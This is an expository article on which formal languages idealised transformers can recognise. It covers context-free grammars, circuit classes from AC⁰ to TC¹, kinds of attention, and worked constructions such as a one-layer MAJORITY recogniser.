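# What idealised transformers can recognise: architecture assumptions and proofs for context-free languages

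## Background on languages, grammars and circuits

A transformer, the kind of neural network behind essentially all large language models, takes in a sequence of symbols and updates a vector of numbers at every position in parallel. Theorists also study the transformer as a mathematical object, apart from any trained model, and ask which formal languages it can recognise, as earlier researchers did for finite automata and Turing machines. The answer depends on how they define the transformer. *Context-free Recognition with Transformers* (Jerad, Svete and colleagues, 2026) proves that transformers with repeated layers and extra blank input symbols can recognise every context-free language. Linguists and programmers use this class of languages to describe nested syntax. The proof draws on formal language theory, which sorts languages by the grammars that generate them, and circuit complexity,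 which sorts them by the size and depth of the circuits that recognise them.

### Strings, languages and finite automata

An alphabet is a finite, non-empty set of symbols, such as {0, 1}. A string is a finite sequence of symbols from the alphabet. The empty string, written ε, has length zero. A language is any set of strings. A recogniser for a language is a device that accepts every string in the language and rejects every other string. A device that accepts every string therefore does not recognise the language of palindromes, because it also accepts strings that are not palindromes. N is the length of the input.

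The simplest recogniser of interest, the finite automaton, has a finite set of states, including one start state and some accepting states. A table gives the next state for each pair of current state and input symbol. The automaton goes through the string once from left to right and accepts if it finishes in an accepting state. A language is regular if some finite automaton recognises it. PARITY, the set of bit strings with an odd number of 1s, is regular because an automaton can recognise it with two states, "even so far" and "odd so far", switching between them at each 1.

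Finite memory limits which languages a finite automaton can recognise. The language aⁿbⁿ contains every string of n a's followed by n b's. If an automaton has m states, then among any m + 1 strings of a's with different lengths, two must leave it in the same state. Suppose these two have lengths i and j. If the automaton accepts i a's followed by i b's, it also accepts j a's followed by i b's, which is not in the language. So aⁿbⁿ is not regular.

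### Context-free grammars

A context-free grammar generates strings by rewriting. It has a finite set of nonterminals (placeholder symbols, written in capitals), an alphabet of terminals, a start symbol S, and a finite set of rules that each replace one nonterminal with a string of terminals and nonterminals. For example, the grammar S → aSb | ε, where the bar separates alternatives, generates the strings aⁿbⁿ. A derivation is a sequence of rewriting steps, such as S ⇒ aSb ⇒ aaSbb ⇒ aabb. The language of a grammar is the set of terminal strings that can be derived from S, and a language is context-free if some context-free grammar generates it. Every regular language is context-free.

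A parse tree shows a derivation without the order of its steps. The root is S, the children of each nonterminal are the symbols that replaced it, and the leaves, read from left to right, spell the string. Recognising a string means deciding whether it has a parse tree.

Parsing algorithms usually assume Chomsky normal form, which allows only rules of the shape A → BC (one nonterminal becomes two) and A → a (one nonterminal becomes one terminal), plus S → ε if the language contains the empty string. Every context-free language has a grammar in this form. For example, the rules S → AT, S → AB, T → SB, A → a and B → b generate aⁿbⁿ for n at least 1. The form is useful because its parse trees have a predictable shape. Deriving a non-empty string of length N always takes exactly N − 1 applications of A → BC rules and N applications of A → a rules, and no node has more than two children. The parallel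 parsing algorithm used in the result of Jerad and colleagues cuts such trees into pieces of similar size.

A grammar is ambiguous if some string has more than one parse tree. The grammar S → SS | a is ambiguous because it can build aaa by grouping either the first two symbols or the last two. The number of trees grows quickly with the length of the string, and a string of ten a's has 4,862. In an unambiguous grammar, every string in the language has exactly one tree. The grammar S → [S]S | ε, which generates the balanced strings of square brackets, is unambiguous because the opening bracket at the start of a string has only one possible partner.

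A context-free language is unambiguous if at least one unambiguous grammar generates it. The grammar S → SS | a is ambiguous, but its language is unambiguous because the unambiguous grammar S → aS | a generates the same strings. Some context-free languages have no unambiguous grammar. One example is the set of strings of a's, then b's, then c's in which the number of b's equals the number of a's or the number of c's.

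A linear grammar has at most one nonterminal on the right-hand side of each rule, so the nonterminals in a parse tree form a single path. The palindromes over {a, b} have the linear grammar S → aSa | bSb | a | b | ε. This grammar is unambiguous, but not all linear grammars are. For example, S → aS | Sa | a gives the string aa two parse trees.

### The test languages

Researchers test models on a small set of languages that includes PARITY, aⁿbⁿ, the palindromes and MAJORITY. MAJORITY is the set of bit strings in which more than half of the bits are 1, and it is context-free but not regular.

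Dyck(k) is the language of balanced, properly nested strings over k types of bracket. With two types, ([]) belongs to it but ([)] does not. Its grammar has one rule S → (ᵢ S )ᵢ S for each type i, and the rule S → ε. Dyck languages are especially important because Chomsky and Schützenberger proved in 1963 that every context-free language can be obtained from a Dyck language by keeping only the strings that also belong to some regular language, then replacing each symbol with a fixed string.

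The true Boolean formulas are the bracketed expressions over the constants 0 and 1, with AND (∧), OR (∨) and NOT (¬), that evaluate to 1. That this language is context-free is less obvious, since membership seems to call for calculation. A grammar can do the calculation with two nonterminals, T for true formulas and F for false ones. The rules for T are

T → 1 | (T∧T) | (T∨T) | (T∨F) | (F∨T) | (¬F)

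and the rules for F follow the same pattern. With T as the start symbol the grammar generates the true formulas only. It is unambiguous, because the brackets fix the shape of the tree and the values fix the labels.

### Circuits and circuit classes

A Boolean circuit is an acyclic network of gates that takes bits as input. Each gate computes AND, OR or NOT of its inputs, and one gate gives the output. If the alphabet has more than two symbols, each symbol is encoded as a fixed-length string of bits. The size of a circuit is the number of its gates, its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output, and the fan-in of a gate is the number of wires coming into it. Depth measures parallel time, since all gates at the same level can compute at once. A single circuit handles only one input length, so a recogniser is a family of circuits, one for each length N. The family is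 usually required to be uniform, which means that one simple procedure builds every circuit in it.

Three series of circuit classes matter here. In all three, circuit size is at most polynomial in N, and depth is at most a constant multiple of (log N)ᵈ, written O((log N)ᵈ), for a whole number d.

- NCᵈ allows AND, OR and NOT gates with fan-in at most two.
- ACᵈ allows AND and OR gates with any number of inputs.
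- TCᵈ also allows majority gates with any number of inputs, which output 1 when more than half of their inputs are 1.

When d is zero the depth is a constant. With fan-in two, an output at constant depth can depend on only a constant number of input bits, so NC⁰ is too weak to be useful, and NC¹ is the first class of its series that can take account of the whole input. The classes line up as

AC⁰ ⊊ TC⁰ ⊆ NC¹ ⊆ AC¹ ⊆ TC¹

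where ⊊ marks an inclusion that is certainly strict. A circuit of fan-in two and logarithmic depth can compute a majority, which is why NC¹ contains TC⁰. The next two inclusions hold because each class only relaxes the rules of the one before. The strictness at the start is a theorem of the 1980s, and Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, give the standard witness: MAJORITY takes one gate in TC⁰ and lies outside AC⁰.

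PARITY is also outside AC⁰. A TC⁰ circuit can recognise it by testing in parallel, for every odd number up to N, whether the input has exactly that many 1s, then taking the OR of the results. No finite automaton recognises palindromes, but an AC⁰ circuit can do so by comparing each symbol with its mirror image in parallel and taking the AND of the results. A language's position in the hierarchy of grammars is therefore a poor guide to how hard it is to recognise in parallel. *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (Strobl, Merrill and colleagues, 2023) makes the general point that circuit classes cut across this hierarchy.

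### Completeness, and where the languages fall

A language is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and every other language in the class reduces to it. A reduction translates inputs for one language into inputs for another while preserving the answer, and it must need far less computation than the class allows. For NC¹, constant-depth AC⁰ circuits can compute the reductions. A complete language is therefore among the hardest in its class. If a TC⁰ circuit family recognised one language complete for NC¹, then every language in NC¹ would be in TC⁰ and the two classes would be equal.

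Every regular language lies in NC¹. Each input symbol acts on the automaton's states as a function from states to states, and composition of these functions is associative. A circuit can therefore compose the functions of neighbouring symbols in pairs, then compose the results in pairs, and obtain the function for a whole string of length N after about log N rounds. The circuit's depth grows in proportion to log N, while the number of gates stays proportional to N, as Göller and Manuel (2026) recall in *A Circuit Complexity Trichotomy For Regular Languages*.

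Some regular languages seem to need that depth. One is W(S₅), the set of sequences of permutations of five objects that compose to the identity, returning every object to its starting place. An automaton with 120 states, one for each permutation, recognises it by tracking the product so far. Strobl and colleagues compare W(S₅) to phrases such as "the child of the enemy of Ann", where each step moves the reference from one person to another. In 1989 David Barrington proved that W(S₅) is complete for NC¹, as Samuel Buss had shown in 1987 for the set of true Boolean formulas.

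| Language | Grammar type | Smallest class in the chain known to contain it |
|---|---|---|
| aⁿbⁿ | linear, unambiguous | AC⁰ |
| Palindromes | linear, unambiguous | AC⁰ |
| PARITY | regular | TC⁰ |
| MAJORITY | context-free | TC⁰ |
| Dyck(k) | unambiguous | TC⁰ |
| W(S₅) | regular | NC¹ (complete) |
| True Boolean formulas | unambiguous | NC¹ (complete) |

Work by Walter Ruzzo (1980) and H. Venkateswaran (1991) places all context-free languages in AC¹, so circuits of logarithmic depth can recognise them if gates may have any number of inputs. Some context-free languages are probably not in NC¹. In 1975 Sudborough found one that is complete for NL, the class of problems that a nondeterministic machine can solve with memory proportional to log N. NL lies between NC¹ and AC¹. If Sudborough's language were in NC¹, deterministic machines with that much memory could solve every problem that nondeterministic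 ones can, which few theorists expect.

These placements assume a fixed grammar, with the string as the only input. When the grammar is also part of the input, recognition becomes complete for P, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time, and Ruzzo's and Venkateswaran's bound no longer applies. The theorem of Jerad and colleagues also concerns fixed grammars. It shows that each context-free language has a transformer that recognises it, not that one transformer works for all grammars.

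### The conjecture that TC⁰ differs from NC¹

According to Strobl and colleagues, TC⁰ is widely believed to be smaller than NC¹, but nobody has proved it. Limits on transformers depend heavily on this conjecture. Under common assumptions about numerical precision, a transformer with a fixed number of layers recognises only languages in TC⁰. If TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹, it follows that no such transformer recognises W(S₅) or the set of true Boolean formulas, but the argument fails if the classes are equal.

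Even if the two classes were equal, fixed-depth transformers might not recognise these languages, because TC⁰ is only an upper bound and a given kind of transformer may be much weaker. Equality would cast doubt only on the claim that fixed depth is not enough. A construction that recognises a language works whether or not the conjecture is true.

Since W(S₅) is complete for NC¹, TC⁰ equals NC¹ exactly when constant-depth threshold circuits can recognise W(S₅). In November 2026, Göller and Manuel still wrote conditionally of "any separation" of the two classes. A month earlier, Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) also treated TC⁰ ≠ NC¹ as a conjecture in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*.

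Several related questions were settled in autumn 2026, but none of the results decides whether TC⁰ equals NC¹. An OpenAI model proved the unique games conjecture, which concerns the difficulty of finding approximate solutions, as the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow reported in Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026). Later in October, OpenAI refuted the exponential-time hypothesis, which held that 3-SAT, a standard satisfiability problem, takes time exponential in the number of variables. In November, Anthropic published a proof of VP ≠ VNP, which separates two classes of polynomials by how many additions and multiplications they take to compute. Fortnow writes in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that this proof supplies no technique for separating traditional complexity classes.

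Lower bounds for Boolean circuits remain hard to prove even in weaker settings. According to *Short Point Lists for CNFs and Stronger Constant-Depth Circuit Hardness* (2026), no explicit function was yet known to need more than linearly many gates in a fan-in-two circuit of logarithmic depth. A proof that TC⁰ and NC¹ differ therefore does not look close. The belief that they differ also calls for some caution, because the exponential-time hypothesis was another widely used hardness assumption until a faster algorithm refuted it. The consequences people had drawn from that hypothesis may still be true, as Fortnow noted in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), but they have lost its support. The limits on fixed-depth transformers would be in the same position if TC⁰ turned out to equal NC¹.

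### Expressivity and learnability

A transformer can recognise a language if some setting of its parameters makes it a recogniser, whether or not training could find that setting. This is a question of expressivity. Learnability is the question of whether training on a finite set of examples finds such a setting. A transformer can't learn a language that it can't express, but training can also fail on languages that it can express, and PARITY is the standard example. In 2022, Chiang and Cholak constructed a transformer that recognises PARITY. When Altabaa and colleagues trained small transformers on it in 2026, the models failed to fit even their training data, which the researchers take as a sign that the obstacle is in the optimisation rather than in what the architecture can express.

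## The parts of an idealised transformer

To prove that a transformer can recognise a language, a theorist chooses the parameters by hand and shows that the resulting model accepts exactly the strings in that language. This requires an exact definition of the model. The proofs for context-free languages build on the definition in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025). In that model, a string passes through an embedding, a stack of layers and a final classifier. Each layer has an attention sublayer, which combines information from different positions, and then a feedforward sublayer, which works on each position separately.

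### Embeddings and markers

The string 10110 belongs to MAJORITY because three of its five bits are 1. Jerad and colleagues add a start marker and an end marker to every input, so for this string the model receives seven symbols: start, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, end.

An embedding matrix E turns each symbol into a vector of D numbers, where D is the width of the model. The simplest choice is a one-hot embedding, which gives each symbol its own dimension and puts a 1 there and 0s elsewhere. With four symbols, the symbol 1 becomes (1, 0, 0, 0), 0 becomes (0, 1, 0, 0), the start marker becomes (0, 0, 1, 0) and the end marker becomes (0, 0, 0, 1). Other embeddings work too, as long as different symbols get different vectors.

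The model then adds a position encoding π(i), a vector that depends on the position i but not on the symbol there. The vector at position i therefore starts as

hᵢ = E(wᵢ) + π(i)

where wᵢ is the symbol at that position. All the numbers are rational, so that the model has a finite description.

### Position encodings, and doing without them

Neither kind of sublayer has built-in information about the order of the symbols. If a model has no position encoding and every position can attend to every other, shuffling the symbols between the two markers shuffles the vectors at those positions in the same way and leaves the vector at the end marker unchanged. Such a model can't distinguish the palindrome aba from aab, which isn't a palindrome.

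The original 2017 transformer encoded position i with sines and cosines of i. Theorists often prefer simpler encodings, such as i/n, where n is the number of positions, 1/i, or the pair i and i². *The Transformer Cookbook* (Yang, Watson and colleagues, 2025) collects the constructions that each encoding allows. One reason to choose i/n over i is that i/n never exceeds 1, however long the input.

A model can also do without position encodings if it has a causal mask, which lets each position attend only to itself and earlier positions. *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) uses this setup by default. At position i, the model averages a number that is 1 at the start marker and 0 everywhere else. There are i visible positions, so the average is 1/i. In the example, the seven positions get 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on down to 1/7, so each has a different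 number. Without the mask, all seven would get 1/7, and for unmasked models Merrill and Sabharwal supply i/n as an encoding instead.

The start marker is also optional if the encoding singles out the first position. Under a causal mask, even (−1)ⁱ is enough. Yang and colleagues average −(−1)ⁱ over the visible positions, which gives 1 at the first position and at most 1/3 at every later one.

### The residual stream as memory

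Each sublayer reads a normalised copy of hᵢ, written zᵢ, and computes an update δᵢ. The model adds the update to the vector it already has:

hᵢ′ = hᵢ + δᵢ

The vector that accumulates these updates is called the residual stream. (Normalisation rescales a vector to a standard length. In this model a mask first selects which dimensions the sublayer reads.)

In a proof, the residual stream serves as memory. The theorist divides its D dimensions into named slots, such as "this symbol is a 1" or "the answer so far", and has each sublayer write to slots that still contain 0, so that adding a number stores it. Yang and colleagues compare this to a straight-line program, in which each variable is set once and every later step can read it.

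This causes a problem when a model repeats the same layers, because the second pass would add new values to the old ones. The layers therefore have to empty their slots after use by adding the negative of the stored value. If the slot holds a vector of length 1, a feedforward sublayer can read it exactly and subtract it. For other values, Merrill and Sabharwal use a second copy of the layer that wrote the value, with all its signs flipped. The copy needs the same inputs as the original, so those inputs must still be in memory.

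### Attention moves information between positions

An attention sublayer has one or more heads. Each head has three matrices, Q, K and V, and uses them to compute a query, a key and a value at every position:

qᵢ = Q zᵢ, kᵢ = K zᵢ, vᵢ = V zᵢ

The score of position j, as seen from position i, is the dot product qᵢ · kⱼ. The head converts the scores into weights αᵢⱼ that sum to 1, and outputs the weighted average of the values:

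aᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ vⱼ

The sum runs over all positions, or over positions up to i if there is a causal mask. Merrill and Sabharwal use average-hard attention, which splits the weight equally among the positions with the highest score. With H heads, each head outputs D/H numbers. The sublayer concatenates these outputs and multiplies the result by an output matrix, which determines which slots the update δᵢ goes into. Multiple heads don't add expressivity, since a stack of H single-head layers can compute the same result.

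Most proofs use attention in one of two ways. The first is to count. If Q and K are zero, every score is zero, so the head averages the values at all visible positions with equal weight. If each value is 0 or 1, the average is the number of 1s divided by the number of visible positions.

The second is to look something up at a particular position. The lecture notes *Transformers* (Chiang, 2024) use both in a transformer that simulates a Turing machine. The model has to compute the position of the machine's head on the tape, which is the sum of all its moves so far, each −1, 0 or +1. Uniform attention gives an average instead of a sum, so at step i the model obtains p/i, where p is the head's position. To recover p, the next layer uses the query (2p/i, −1/i) and gives each position j the key (j, j²). The score is then j(2p − j)/i. If p is 3, the scores at positions 1 to 5 are 5, 8, 9, 8 and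 5, all divided by i, and the highest is at position 3. Average-hard attention puts all its weight there, so the layer can copy the number 3, along with the input symbol stored at that position. The position encoding has to supply j and j² for this lookup to work.

### The feedforward sublayer computes truth tables

The feedforward sublayer sees only one position at a time. Its update is

δᵢ = U · ReLU(W zᵢ)

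where W and U are matrices and ReLU replaces every negative number with 0. The numbers between the two matrices are called hidden units.

A single feedforward sublayer can compute any fixed truth table on bits stored at one position. The construction in Yang and colleagues has one hidden unit for each row of the table. For a row with s ones, the unit adds up the bits that should be 1, subtracts the bits that should be 0, subtracts s, adds 1 and applies ReLU. If the bits match the row, the result is 1. Every mismatch lowers the sum by 1, so for any other bits the result is 0. U then adds up the units for the rows whose output is 1. For exclusive or, which is true when exactly one of two bits is 1, this gives

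ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

A table on k bits needs 2ᵏ hidden units. This works for the transition table of a finite automaton, whose size doesn't depend on the input, but not for a table on all N input bits, which would need 2ᴺ units and all the bits at one position.

Some rows need a constant. For example, the unit for "both bits are 1" is ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1). Bias terms would normally supply such constants. Merrill and Sabharwal leave them out, but the embedding can replace them by putting a 1 in a spare slot at every position.

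A feedforward sublayer can't test exactly whether a number is greater than 0, because the answer jumps from 0 to 1 and ReLU networks compute only continuous functions. It can produce a steep ramp between 0 and 1, which gives the right answer as long as no input falls on the ramp. Averages over long strings can come arbitrarily close to 0, so no single ramp works for every length.

### A difference in notation

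In their appendix, Jerad and colleagues write a layer as normalisation, then attention, then a feedforward network, and include the residual sum only in the attention formula. Taken literally, these formulas replace the vector with the feedforward output instead of adding the two, and they add the attention output to the normalised vector instead of the original. This is probably just a shortcut, since they say they use Merrill and Sabharwal's idealisation.

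Leaving the sum out of the feedforward formula would make little difference. Every number x equals ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), so a feedforward network with 2D extra hidden units can add its input to its output, or cancel a sum that is already there. This works exactly only if the network receives the original vector, because it generally can't recover the original length from a normalised copy.

### The acceptance rule

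After the last layer, a linear classifier reads the vector at the last position, which can attend to the whole input even under a causal mask. Jerad and colleagues take the dot product of this vector with a fixed vector θ, apply the sigmoid function and accept if the result is greater than 0.5, which is the same as the dot product being greater than 0. Merrill and Sabharwal instead compute a score for every symbol in the alphabet, and the model accepts if the symbol that stands for "accept" scores highest.

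### MAJORITY in one layer

A single layer with uniform attention is enough to recognise MAJORITY. The model has width 5: the four one-hot dimensions from before and a fifth slot for the result, which starts at 0. It has one head and no position encoding. Q and K are zero. V subtracts the second dimension from the first, so the value is +1 for the symbol 1, −1 for the symbol 0 and 0 for the markers. On 10110, the head at the end marker sees the following:

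| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol | start | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | end |
| Value | 0 | +1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Weight | 1/7 | 1/7 | 1/7 | 1/7 | 1/7 | 1/7 | 1/7 |

The values add up to 1, so the weighted average is 1/7. The output matrix writes this to the fifth slot, changing the vector at the end marker from (0, 0, 0, 1, 0) to (0, 0, 0, 1, 1/7). The feedforward sublayer isn't needed, so its matrices are zero. With θ = (0, 0, 0, 0, 1), the dot product is 1/7 and the model accepts. Changing the middle bit to 0 gives the string 10010, for which the average is −1/7 and the model rejects.

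Normalisation doesn't affect the answer. The seven starting vectors all have the same mean and the same length, so normalisation shifts and rescales them in the same way. The shift cancels when V subtracts one dimension from the other, and rescaling by a positive factor can't change the sign.

For a string of length N, the result is the number of 1s minus the number of 0s, divided by N + 2. The same parameters therefore work for every length. A tie gives 0, so the model correctly rejects it. Under the convention in Chiang's notes, a model accepts when its output is at least 0, so this one would wrongly accept ties. Giving the start marker the value −1/2 would fix this, because the difference between the two counts is always a whole number.

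### Departures from deployed models

Merrill and Sabharwal list two "minor differences from practice" in their definition: average-hard attention, and the mask that selects dimensions before normalisation. The table adds several others that are common in this kind of theory.

| Part | Idealised model | Deployed models | Effect on what the model can recognise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | shared by the highest-scoring positions | some weight at every position (softmax) | none with enough padding, possibly large without it |
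| Normalisation | can cover selected dimensions | covers the whole vector | lets a proof read one slot without interference from others |
| Precision | bits per number grow with log N | fixed number of bits | large |
| Depth | may grow with input length | usually fixed | large |
| Hidden units | as many as the proof needs | usually 4D | none, since the theorist can increase D |
| Output | accept or reject | probabilities for the next symbol | a different task |

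The entries for attention, precision and depth come from Svete, Merrill and colleagues (2026). *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* studies transformers whose input is padded with blank symbols as working space, where the number of blanks can be any polynomial in N. With a fixed number of layers, these models recognise exactly the languages in uniform AC⁰ if precision is constant, and exactly those in uniform TC⁰ if it grows with log N. Repeating layers (log N)ᵈ times raises these classes to ACᵈ and TCᵈ. Greater width makes no difference once each position can hold about log N bits in total, the minimum needed to tell N positions apart.

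The MAJORITY example shows why precision matters. When a string has one more 1 than 0s, the result is 1/(N + 2), which shrinks as the string gets longer. If the model keeps eight bits after the binary point and rounds to the nearest value, the result becomes 0 when N is greater than 510, and the model can't tell a narrow majority from a tie. No construction with constant precision can recognise MAJORITY, because constant precision keeps the model inside AC⁰, even with padding, and MAJORITY lies outside it.

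Svete and colleagues show that softmax attention can reproduce average-hard attention exactly, but their construction adjusts the softmax temperature, which controls how sharply the weight is concentrated, to the input length. They leave open whether a softmax model with the same parameters for all lengths can do this. Merrill and Sabharwal note that a trained model can learn a temperature close to zero, which approximates average-hard attention well at a given length but becomes inaccurate on longer strings.

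## Kinds of attention and what each can recognise

The MAJORITY model in the previous section works because its attention head averages over the whole string. A head that could copy from only one position couldn't do this, and no fixed number of layers of such heads would help. The rule that turns scores into weights therefore affects which languages a transformer can recognise. The mask, which determines the positions a head can attend to, also affects this.

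### From scores to weights

Deployed models use softmax. For scores s₁, …, sₙ and a temperature τ > 0, the weight of position j is

αⱼ = exp(sⱼ/τ) / Σₖ exp(sₖ/τ)

Softmax attention gives position j the weight exp(sⱼ/τ) / Σₖ exp(sₖ/τ), where sⱼ is the position's score and τ is the temperature. Every position gets some weight, and a lower temperature moves weight towards the highest scores. Dividing the numerator and denominator by exp(m/τ), where m is the highest score, turns the term for position j into exp(−(m − sⱼ)/τ). As τ approaches 0, this term stays at 1 for positions with the highest score and shrinks to 0 for the others, so the highest-scoring positions come to share the weight equally. This is average-hard attention, which Merrill, Sabharwal and Smith (2021) call saturated attention in *Saturated Transformers are Constant-Depth Threshold Circuits*.

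Unique-hard attention gives all the weight to a single position, so it needs a rule for ties. *Formal Language Recognition by Hard Attention Transformers* (Hao, Angluin and Frank, 2022) and *The Role of Logic and Automata in Understanding Transformers* (2025) use the leftmost of the tied positions. *Masked Hard-Attention Transformers Recognize Exactly the Star-Free Languages* (Yang, Chiang and Angluin, 2023) allows leftmost or rightmost. Softmax can't break a tie at any temperature, because equal scores get equal weights.

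Suppose a head scores four positions 2, 1, 2 and 0, and their values are 1, 0, 0 and 1. Positions 1 and 3 tie for the highest score. The table shows the weights, rounded to three decimals, and the head's output, which is the weighted average of the values.

| Rule | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, τ = 1 | 0.399 | 0.147 | 0.399 | 0.054 | 0.454 |
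| Softmax, τ = 1/2 | 0.464 | 0.063 | 0.464 | 0.009 | 0.473 |
| Average-hard | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Unique-hard, leftmost | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Unique-hard, rightmost | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

At τ = 1/10, softmax leaves only about 0.00002 of the weight outside the tied positions.

Average-hard attention can simulate unique-hard attention if the scores never tie. Hao and colleagues break ties by subtracting a small penalty j/M from the score of position j, so that attention selects the leftmost of the tied positions. M grows with the input length because it must be large enough that the penalties never reverse the order of two different scores. This method also requires position encodings and enough precision to store the penalties.

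### Masks and position information

Without a mask, the head at position i can attend to every position. A causal mask limits it to positions j ≤ i, and a strict causal mask limits it to positions j < i, which excludes position i itself. Deployed language models use the non-strict mask, but several proofs need the strict one.

The previous section showed how a causal mask and a start marker give position i the number 1/i, a method that depends on averaging. Unique-hard attention can get information about order from a strict causal mask instead. If all scores are equal and the rightmost position wins, the head at position i copies from position i − 1, which gives each position the symbol just before it. The first position has nothing to attend to and receives a vector of zeros, which marks it as first.

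A non-strict mask is less useful to a unique-hard head. Suppose a string contains the same symbol twice in a row. Both copies start with the same vector and can attend to the same vectors in the same order, except that the repeated vector appears twice for the second copy. A unique-hard head therefore retrieves the same vector for both, so the copies remain identical in every layer and the model can't distinguish ab from aab. Yang, Chiang and Angluin prove that the languages unique-hard models can recognise with strict masks but not with non-strict ones are exactly those in which repeating a symbol can change whether a string belongs.

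### Equalities and bounds

The table lists the main results for transformers with a fixed number of layers. An equality identifies exactly which languages a model can recognise, while an upper bound only excludes some languages and a lower bound only shows that the model can recognise certain ones.

| Model | Languages | Result | MAJORITY | PARITY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unique-hard, strict causal mask, no position encodings | star-free | equality | no | no |
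| Unique-hard, no mask, any position encodings | inside AC⁰ | upper bound | no | no |
| Average-hard or softmax, log precision | inside TC⁰ | upper bound | yes | yes, with position encodings |
| Softmax, causal mask, growing precision | at least those with C-RASP programs | lower bound | yes | no C-RASP program |
| Softmax or average-hard, strict causal mask, fixed precision, no position encodings | definable in a two-variable logic | equality | no | no |

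### Causally masked unique-hard attention and the star-free languages

The star-free languages are the regular languages that can be built from single symbols, the empty string and the empty set using only union, concatenation and complement, without the star, the repetition operator of regular expressions. The language (ab)*, which contains ab repeated any number of times, is star-free even though it is usually written with a star. Over the alphabet {a, b}, it is the complement of the set of strings that start with b, end with a, or contain aa or bb. The set of strings of a's with even length isn't star-free, because recognising it requires counting modulo 2.

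Yang, Chiang and Angluin prove that unique-hard transformers with strict causal masks and no position encodings recognise exactly the star-free languages. The proof relies on linear temporal logic, which earlier logicians had shown to define the same class. A formula is true or false at each position of a string. The simplest formulas are true wherever a particular symbol appears, and larger ones combine these with AND, OR, NOT and the operator "since". The formula "φ since ψ" is true at position i if ψ is true at some earlier position and φ is true at every position in between.

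A single attention head can compute "φ since ψ" at position i. It gives a score of 1 to every earlier position where ψ is true or φ is false, and 0 to the rest, with ties going to the rightmost position. The value at each position is 1 if ψ is true there and 0 otherwise. If any position scores 1, the head reads the most recent one. If ψ is true there, the formula is true. Otherwise, both ψ and φ are false there, so no earlier position can make the formula true. If no position scores 1, the head reads position i − 1, where ψ is false, and returns 0.

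The proof of the converse turns a transformer into a formula. With an alphabet of k symbols and no position encodings, only k vectors can occur at the start. After a layer with one head, the vector at a position depends only on its previous vector and the vector the head fetched, if any, so there are at most k(k + 1) possibilities. The number stays finite after any fixed number of layers. A formula can therefore express which vector each position holds and describe the fetch as a search for the most recent position with the highest available score.

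Balanced brackets with a limit on nesting depth form a star-free language. For depth 2, Yang, Chiang and Angluin give a program that first marks every adjacent pair `()`. In `(())(()())`, this marks the six inner brackets and leaves `()()`. The program then checks that, among the unmarked brackets, each opening bracket comes just before a closing one and each closing bracket just after an opening one. With `((()))`, the unmarked brackets are `(())`, so the check fails at the first bracket. This program uses information from both the left and the right, but a strict causal mask is enough when the model gives its answer at the last position.

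Each added layer lets this kind of model recognise more languages. For every k, k + 1 layers can recognise the strings over {a, b, c} that contain k + 1 consecutive a's once all c's are deleted, but k layers can't. Since every star-free language is regular, though, no number of layers is enough for aⁿbⁿ.

Position encodings can extend the range of languages the model recognises. With sines and cosines of rational frequency, it recognises exactly the regular languages in AC⁰, including the even-length strings of a's. An encoding that marks the middle of the string lets it recognise the language of strings #aᵐ#bᵐ#, which isn't regular.

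### Unmasked unique-hard attention stays inside AC⁰

With position encodings, a unique-hard model without a mask can recognise palindromes in two layers. Hao and colleagues trace such a model on the string abcca followed by an end marker. In the first layer, each position attends to its mirror image and records whether the two symbols differ, as they do at positions 2 and 4. In the second layer, the end marker attends to the leftmost position with a mismatch. The end marker always counts as a mismatch, so it attends to itself only if there are no other mismatches. Here it attends to position 2, and the model rejects the string.

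However, the model can recognise only languages in AC⁰, even if the functions inside it are arbitrary. To prove this, Hao and colleagues replace every vector with a record of how the model obtained it. The initial record contains the symbol, the position i and the length n, which take about 2 log n bits. In each layer, a position's record is extended with the records retrieved by its H heads, so it grows by a factor of H + 1. After a fixed number of layers, it still has only c log n bits for some constant c. A truth table on that many bits has nᶜ rows, so a circuit of depth 3 and polynomial size can compute any function of a record.

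The circuit must also select the position that attention would choose. It compares all pairs of scores in parallel. For each position j, one AND gate checks that its score is at least as high as every other score, and another checks that no position further left also has the highest score. A layer of AND and OR gates then copies the record from the selected position. Each transformer layer therefore adds a constant amount of depth to the circuit.

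Because the functions may be arbitrary, there may be no simple procedure for building these circuits, so the bound is AC⁰ without the uniformity requirement. The bound is also not tight, since Kolaitis and Sengupta cite a 2024 result by Barceló and colleagues that some languages in AC⁰ have no recogniser with unique hard attention.

The full Dyck languages are also outside AC⁰. Hao and colleagues show this with a reduction from the language of bit strings with equally many 0s and 1s, which is not in AC⁰. Given a string of length n, the reduction replaces each 0 with an opening bracket and each 1 with a closing bracket, then adds n opening brackets in front and n closing brackets behind. The brackets in front ensure that every closing bracket has a partner, so the result is balanced exactly when the original string has equally many 0s and 1s. An AC⁰ circuit for Dyck(1) would therefore give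 an AC⁰ circuit for the bit-string language.

### Averaging reaches MAJORITY and PARITY

The argument for AC⁰ fails when a head can average, because the average may depend on any of the 2ⁿ subsets of the n positions, and log n bits are too few to record which one. Averaging lets a transformer recognise MAJORITY, which no unique-hard model can do. The one-layer model from the previous section also works with softmax, because all its scores are equal.

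PARITY also separates the classes. It isn't star-free, because it requires counting modulo 2. Furst, Saxe and Sipser proved in 1984 that it is outside AC⁰. Their proof fixes most of the input bits at random, after which a small constant-depth circuit depends on very few of the remaining bits. PARITY still depends on every remaining bit, so the circuit can't compute it.

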